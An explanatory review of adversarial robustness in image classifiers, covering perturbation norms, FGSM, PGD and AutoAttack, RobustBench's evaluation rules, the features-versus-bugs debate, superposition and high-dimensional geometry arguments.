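# Robustness of neural classifiers to small adversarial perturbations, and defences built on signal processing and structured priors

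## Small perturbations and how robustness is measured

A neural classifier is a program that uses numerical weights, fitted to labelled examples, to sort inputs such as photographs, speech recordings or radio signals into a fixed set of classes. The best classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary inputs. But researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to an input can make almost any of them give a wrong label, often when a person cannot see or hear any difference. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that its labels stay correct when an attacker chooses the change.

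The most successful defence so far, adversarial training, trains the network on examples that an attack algorithm alters anew at each step. Other defences use structured priors, which are knowledge about the signal or the task that a designer builds into the classifier rather than leaving the network to learn it from labels. A designer might filter out detail that natural images rarely contain, or limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Comparing these defences requires an exact definition of "small" and a strong attack to test them against.

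### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that turns this list, x, into ten class scores, z₁ to z₁₀, and it labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

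Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the scores are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and takes −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

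An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead. The same calculation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker adjusts those values to increase the loss.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label l, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly, so they used the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, adjusting the weighting until the label changed to l. They tested several classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. The search succeeded on every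 network for every image they tried. They also took a random selection of photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and changed them so that it labelled them all "ostrich".

Adversarial perturbations are surprising because random noise of the same size causes few extra errors. On images of digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) produced a 100% error rate in the network they were made for. Gaussian noise of the same size gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, barely above the rate on clean images. Even with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly.

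The perturbations could also fool networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested one network's adversarial examples on another. At their original strength, examples made for a network trained on the first half caused only 5.9% errors in its counterpart trained on the second. Amplifying the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

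### What counts as small, and what counts as robust

Most of the literature measures the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm allowed. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, no pixel value can change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a common image file. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by that much, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which an attacker can spread evenly, at about 2.3 steps per value, or concentrate on a few pixels.

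The norm and radius form part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds the attacker's goal, which is usually to cause any wrong label. Most academic work assumes the "white-box" setting, where the attacker knows the whole classifier, including its weights. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses radii established in earlier work, which are small enough that the true label should not change. It also notes that resisting such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours. The norms only approximate "a person would not notice", and much of their appeal is that they are easy to work with mathematically.

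Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Researchers would also like to know the share it labels correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows, but computing this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so they bound it from above and below. Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share still correct under the strongest attack tried. It may overestimate the true figure, because a better attack may exist. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the radius succeeds, so it is a lower bound. The two are often far apart, but they can be close for networks trained for provable robustness. One such small network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of work by Croce and colleagues, has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, though its clean accuracy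 is only 44.73%.

The network at the bottom of the same CIFAR-10 table is a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training, meaning that it was trained without adversarial attacks. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, and its robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 is 0.0%. In a separate RobustBench table for natural corruptions such as fog, which are plainly visible but not designed to fool the network, its accuracy is 73.46%.

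The margin and the Lipschitz constant also help explain such a collapse. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ, and an attack succeeds when it drives the margin below zero. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the score function z can magnify a change in its input, so ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for all x and δ. If both norms are Euclidean, a perturbation of length ε can change the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε, so no attack of that size can succeed on an image whose margin is larger than √2·L·ε.

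But the upper bounds that can be proved for L tend to be very large. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each of AlexNet's eight layers separately, with values ranging from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. The product of these values, which bounds L for the whole network, is about 790,000. They note that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

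### A linear example

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered finely through image space. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the failures much more simply, as a result of networks behaving too much like linear functions.

Take a single score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, for a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 numbers, and let the weights have average size m, ignoring sign. The attacker may move each number by up to ε = 8/255. The most damaging choice moves every number by the full amount, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score falls by

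ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n = (8/255) × 3,072 × m ≈ 96m.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each number. The individual changes are as large as before but mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a typical size (standard deviation), if the weights are all about equally large, of

ε·m·√n = (8/255) × √3,072 × m ≈ 1.7m.

The ratio between the two is √3,072, or about 55. It drops somewhat when the weights vary in size, to about 44 if they follow a bell curve. The chosen pattern still has dozens of times the effect, even though each pixel moves the same distance in both cases.

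This explains why a classifier can handle random noise and still fail under attack, and why training on noisy images helps so little. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with random ±ε noise on every pixel, their attack still produced an 86.2% error rate, compared with 89.4% without the noise. It also explains why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable. The error rate of one that distinguished threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25, a large radius, but one at which people can still read the digits easily. If networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, a perturbation that fools one will often fool another.

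The example doesn't show whether 96m is enough to change the predicted class, because that depends on the margin, which can also grow with the number of pixels. If two classes differed by much more than 8/255 on most pixels, a linear classifier could add up those differences and still classify correctly under attack. A classifier is vulnerable when its accuracy comes from summing many faint cues, each smaller than the change the attacker may make. The arithmetic doesn't show that trained networks must rely on such cues.

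Deep networks are not linear, either. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into a vast number of regions and are linear within each one. Goodfellow's argument works best if an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing the region boundaries along lines through an image. The two versions lay in different regions, and the line towards the adversarial example crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems a little strong, since a network's output can stay nearly linear across many regions if their slopes are similar, and Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted scores that ran in long straight stretches. But the linear explanation is clearly incomplete, and theorists are still working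 on the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Two basic attacks

Whatever its standing as an explanation, the linear view gave Goodfellow and colleagues a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as linear around the image and takes the worst step for that approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values of x.
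2. Set x′ = x + ε·sign(g), so that each value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The 89.4% error rate required only one gradient computation per image, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. FGSM finds the exact optimal perturbation for a two-class linear classifier. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the step, so a single long step can overshoot or follow a direction that soon stops increasing the loss.

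Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and checks the slope again at each. The version in general use comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues:

1. Start from a random point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
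3. Project back into the allowed region: return any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and clip to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run reaches a wrong label.

Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ until its length is at most ε. Madry and colleagues found that different random starts often reached similar loss values, which is some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

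### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail badly, which makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size, which may be poorly chosen, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack can't use it to find a perturbation. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant causes this without changing its predictions. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attacks follow, but small perturbations can still cause errors. One CIFAR-10 network they tested had 81.30% accuracy on clean images, 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy, and 41.16% under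 an attack using a different loss.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far, with settings that nobody has to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress slows, and the search then resumes from the best point found.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In the version AutoAttack uses, this takes the correct class's lead over a chosen wrong class and divides it by a gap among the top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
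- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, looks at the resulting scores and keeps what helps, for up to 5,000 queries.

The variety matters because each attack does poorly on at least one model. On its worst model, APGD-CE left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

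Still, AutoAttack is a search, so its failure to find an adversarial perturbation does not prove that none exists. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test. For example, a network built on "k-winners-take-all" units, which keep only the largest activations in each layer, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. Square Attack has less access to the network than the other three attacks in AutoAttack, but it had outperformed them, which suggested that they were missing perturbations. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this happens by more than 0.2 points. The robust accuracy of another RobustBench entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused perturbations made for the network it was built on.

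### What the leaderboard admits

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench's maintainers test entries with AutoAttack and publish a lower robust accuracy if another attack finds one. They exclude three kinds of classifier.

They exclude classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, as happens when a first stage rounds pixel values to a few levels and the output changes only in jumps. A gradient attack then has no gradient to follow unless the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, which has to be tailored to the classifier. They also exclude classifiers with random components, because the noise spoils the gradient estimates and the label for one image can differ from run to run, which slightly changes what robust accuracy means. Finally, they exclude classifiers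 that solve an optimisation problem for each input before giving a label, because computing gradients through the solver takes a great deal of computation or is impractical.

Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The RobustBench software page makes an exception for designs that come with proofs. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and offer to lift them once someone finds a reliable standard test.

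Many signal-processing methods break one of these rules, including rounding the pixels, adding noise before classification and solving a sparse-coding problem for every image. The evidence for such a defence is only as good as the adaptive attack used to test it, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of that particular defence.

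## How training for accuracy selects fragile features

The most influential explanation for why trained classifiers depend on thousands of faint cues is that training for accuracy does nothing to discourage this. The loss falls whenever the scores follow the labels more closely, whether the improvement comes from the outline of an animal or a faint texture that an attacker can reverse.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines fragile features for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after the worst allowed perturbation of every image, so that E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.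 A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust, or fragile. The ordinary loss depends only on usefulness, so standard training uses fragile features as readily as robust ones.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which training for accuracy severely damages robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

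With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, while one that uses a single weak feature does barely better than chance. But averaging n weak features reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√n and leaves the mean at 0.03·y, so with all 10,000 the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side.

Now let an attacker move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06·y from each weak feature changes its mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, which is what the opposite class would produce. The bell curve then gives these accuracies:

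| Weak features averaged | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| 2,500 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The classifier that uses only x₁ remains 95% accurate under attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. Standard training produces a classifier that is five points more accurate on clean inputs but lacks this robustness.

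Combining the features differently doesn't help. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share A of the clean inputs whose reliable feature is right, and a share B of those whose reliable feature is wrong. Its clean error rate is pA + (1 − p)B. After the attack, an input whose reliable feature is right looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier therefore labels the attacked input correctly only if it mislabels that clean input, which happens for a share B. By the same reasoning, it correctly labels a share A of the attacked inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A, which is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate because p is at least one half.

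For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they are derived from the true distribution, not a sample. Tsipras and colleagues also proved, for a standard kind of linear classifier and slightly larger η, that minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss on attacked inputs makes both accuracies equal to p.

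The model assumes that no robust feature is always right, and the trade-off would vanish if p were 1. People recognise most photographs despite small perturbations, which suggests that photographs contain nearly reliable features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that networks might depend on such patterns even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

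Real data show a similar pattern. In linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training put no weight on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

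On CIFAR-10, a standard network had 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reduced that to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%, while robust accuracy at the same radii rose from under 1% to 69.92%, 57.79% and 41.93%. The drop in clean accuracy depends on the amount of data, and with few training images, especially of digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations could generally fool the more accurate ones. These results fit the model, but they don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs, since a better training method might reduce it.

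### Removing fragile features, and training on nothing else

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the training images and leaving the training method alone. In their first experiment they tried to strip the fragile features out of CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, at ℓ2 radius 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
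3. Adjust its pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer nearly match those for x.
4. Give the result the label of x, and train a new network on these images by standard training.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so any feature that the adversarially trained network does not use should carry no information about the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. All accuracies below are on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

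| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

So standard training can produce a fairly robust network from the right images, which rules out the claim that it causes vulnerability regardless of the data. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and this gap later became part of the dispute.

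The second experiment kept the fragile features and made the visible ones useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within ℓ2 radius 0.5, until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class for training. For example, they labelled a photograph of a cat "deer" once the network classified it as a deer, although a person would still clearly see a cat.

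A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. When the wrong class was chosen at random, the network's accuracy was 63.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. A stricter version of the experiment moved every label to the next class, so cats were labelled "deer" and deer were labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call an ordinary cat a deer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet, and the network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

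The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the new class that also holds in untouched photographs. This helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

### Features and bugs

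In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a debate about these experiments, introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. One worry was that the perturbations might have carried faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only features that he could prove were robust. Its test accuracy was 23.5% with random labels, which showed some leakage, but 6.81% with shifted labels, which is below chance. The 43.7% result with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the result with random labels, although the accuracy is lower.

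Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. He showed that networks could also learn from another model's mistakes without any adversarial perturbation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the network was copying but did not accept this as an objection. The new network did not do badly on ordinary photographs, as it would have if the features it copied had no value there.

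Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples carry no such information. He designed perturbations to fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classified the image correctly. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, about as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of the examples fooled a freshly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his examples, the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 2.5%, versus 23.7% with PGD examples. The new network had learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels.

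Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning errors peculiar to one trained network rather than patterns in the data. He also objects to the formal definition of a fragile feature. For any robust feature, it is possible to construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all natural images, so every dataset contains fragile features by that definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad and rest their case on the experiments. Engstrom and colleagues also say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that these features would remain even if the bugs were repaired.

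How much does each contribute? Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure this. They attacked one network, then passed the image and its adversarial version through four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the four networks' average output changes as much as it would between clean images of the two classes, the score is about 1 and the attack has altered a shared feature. If their output hardly changes, the score is near 0 and the example is a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

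| ℓ∞ radius | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful perturbations, and fragile features dominate when larger perturbations are allowed. But the 0.2% covers only what ordinary PGD finds, and Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at the same radius. The score also treats transferring to similar networks as equivalent to using a feature of the data, which Crawford and colleagues state as an assumption. To support it, they separately tested adversarial images under random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the non-transferring examples returned to the correct label.

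The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to alter a shared feature stayed at about 3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255. A defence that only smooths a network's irregularities could therefore do well against very small perturbations but still fail at the usual radius.

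Crawford and colleagues also explain why training on the "stripped" images of Ilyas and colleagues gives less robustness than adversarial training. In their repeat of the experiment, the network trained on stripped images had 42.2% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, while the adversarially trained network had 83.2% and 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken such a gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 altered shared features, which suggests that bugs were not the main reason for the gap. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned fragile features again from images meant to contain none. A dataset does not determine how a network computes its answer, and a network can detect a robust pattern by adding together fragile parts of it. This limits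 how much robustness can be gained by cleaning the training data.

### When training passes over a robust solution

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier is both accurate and robust. In other settings, such a classifier exists but standard training doesn't find it. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features, where the first alone would separate the classes perfectly and robustly. The second feature is also predictive, so standard training uses both and produces a boundary that small perturbations can push inputs across.

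Nakkiran produced the same outcome with noisy labels. His images were all black or all white (−1 or +1 in every pixel), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A standard deep network learned a robust boundary after one pass through 10,000 training images. Further training, to 99.9% accuracy on those images, forced it to fit the wrong labels too. Fitting them required its scores to change sharply between nearly identical images, which requires a large Lipschitz constant. By the end, a perturbation of 0.01 changed the network's prediction for almost every test image.

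Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce fragile networks even when the labels are clean. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. After such a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent with very small steps keeps changing the weights, tending towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for achieving a given margin with the smallest possible weights. This tendency is called implicit bias because it is not written into the loss. For training points at nearly right angles to one another, they proved that all such solutions are fragile, even though robust networks that fit the same points exist. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result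 for clustered data and showed that the fragile solutions classify new, unaltered inputs well.

A rough calculation shows how a network can have a large margin relative to its weights and still be fooled by a small change to the image. Suppose the data form k clusters whose centres are at right angles and about √d from the origin, where d is the number of input values. A robust network could give each cluster its own hidden unit, with a threshold high enough to ignore the others. Sharing units among clusters reaches the same margin with smaller weights, but each unit then responds to many clusters. An attacker can add 1/k of every centre to the input, with each sign chosen to favour the wrong class. The effects of these k steps on the score add up, but because the steps are at right angles, their combined length is only √(d/k). The centres are √(2d) apart, so with 100 clusters the perturbation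 is about a fourteenth of that distance, ignoring constants.

The theorems make strong assumptions, though. Real classifiers have many layers, and their training stops long before the limit that the proofs describe. Photographs are also not at nearly right angles to each other, since two photographs usually share broad areas of light and dark. The results show that gradient descent can find a fragile solution even when a robust one exists, but they don't show how much of an image classifier's vulnerability has this cause.

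### More features than neurons

Superposition is another reason for sharing. A layer with n neurons can represent n features without overlap by giving each a direction at right angles to the rest. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than n by letting the directions overlap slightly. When feature i is active at strength aᵢ, feature j then also appears active, at a strength of aᵢ times the overlap of their directions. On ordinary images few features are active at once, and the network can learn thresholds that suppress these small false signals.

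Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose false signals all push one target feature in the same direction. Each signal is tiny, but their sum can pass the threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, except that it applies to a network's internal features instead of its pixels, and an attacker can repeat it at every layer.

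They tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations 10% as long as the average input. However, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

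These experiments changed superposition and measured robustness, and also did the reverse, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the toy networks reconstruct their input rather than classify it, and making features rarer changes the data as well as the superposition. The main results use a single-step gradient attack, though an attack derived exactly from the toy network's structure gave the same trend. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so superposition cannot be the whole explanation.

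Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet18 networks than for standard ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another explanation is possible, because if adversarial training makes a network ignore thousands of weak features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, its activations would be simpler to describe whether or not superposition had caused the original vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images in the last group of layers. That is consistent with an attack on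 many features at once, but to establish that superposition causes the vulnerability, someone would have to reduce it in a real classifier and see robustness rise.

### A built-in assumption that can make things worse

If training alone selects fragile features, building in something true about the task might help. Convolutional networks already have one such structured prior. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, which makes their output largely insensitive to an object's position. This is usually an advantage, since moving an object doesn't change what it is. But Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that it can also bring the classes closer together.

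Their simplest example has two images, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. Grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1, and each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. If the dots are in the same place, a linear classifier can use that pixel alone. An attacker then has to change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary, so the perturbation has ℓ2 length 1. If the score must also stay the same wherever the dot moves, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the other, every pixel must have the same weight, and the score can depend only on the image's average brightness. An attacker can then reach the boundary by changing each pixel by 1/1,024, a perturbation of length 1/32.

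A nonlinear classifier can be shift invariant and still avoid this result. For example, it could find the pixel furthest from grey and check its sign. This rule ignores position and would withstand perturbations up to a length of about 0.7. But Singla and colleagues proved that training an extremely wide shift-invariant network on this example leads to the linear boundary. They also found that more shift-invariant networks were less robust in tests with realistic designs and real images, which the proof does not cover.

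## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes vulnerability unavoidable

If training selects fragile features, a better training method might avoid them. But several theorists have argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier that makes some mistakes will have a mistake close to almost every input, whatever its design or training.

### The impossibility argument

The argument rests on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. If you paint one hemisphere of an ordinary sphere of radius 1, then every point within 0.1 of it, the painted share of the surface rises from 50% to 55%. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same step leaves only about one point in 70 million unpainted. Any other shape that covers half the surface grows at least as much.

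Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, turned this fact into a theorem about classifiers. They use a concentration function, α(b). Take any set that holds at least half of the probability and add every point within distance b of it. The largest probability that can still lie outside is α(b). In a concentrated distribution, α(b) is tiny even when b is small. The proof is short:

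1. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share e of inputs, where e is larger than α(b₁).
2. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If they didn't, the inputs further away would make up at least half, and all but α(b₁) of the distribution would lie within b₁ of them. The errors are too numerous to fit into the remainder, so one of them would be within b₁ of an input that is supposed to be further away.
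3. Now start from that majority and add another distance b₂. At most α(b₂) of the inputs remain outside.

If a classifier misclassifies 1% of points on the 3,072-dimensional unit sphere, 99% of all points lie within about 0.084 of an error. Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in this way, as measured by the attacker's norm, and that the classifier makes some errors. It shows that nearby errors exist, but not how an attacker could find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time when the input values vary independently, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

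### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task where the first premise certainly holds. The classifier must decide whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

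A PGD search from random points still found errors, even though it kept each point on its own sphere so that the true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

For a given error rate μ, errors are furthest on average from a typical point when they form a single round cap. The average distance is then about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million, so making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the measured distance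 was close to this limit wherever errors were common enough to be counted.

But the theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one exists for this task. The rule "inner sphere if the distance from the centre is below 1.15" is always right and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should learn a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of examples.

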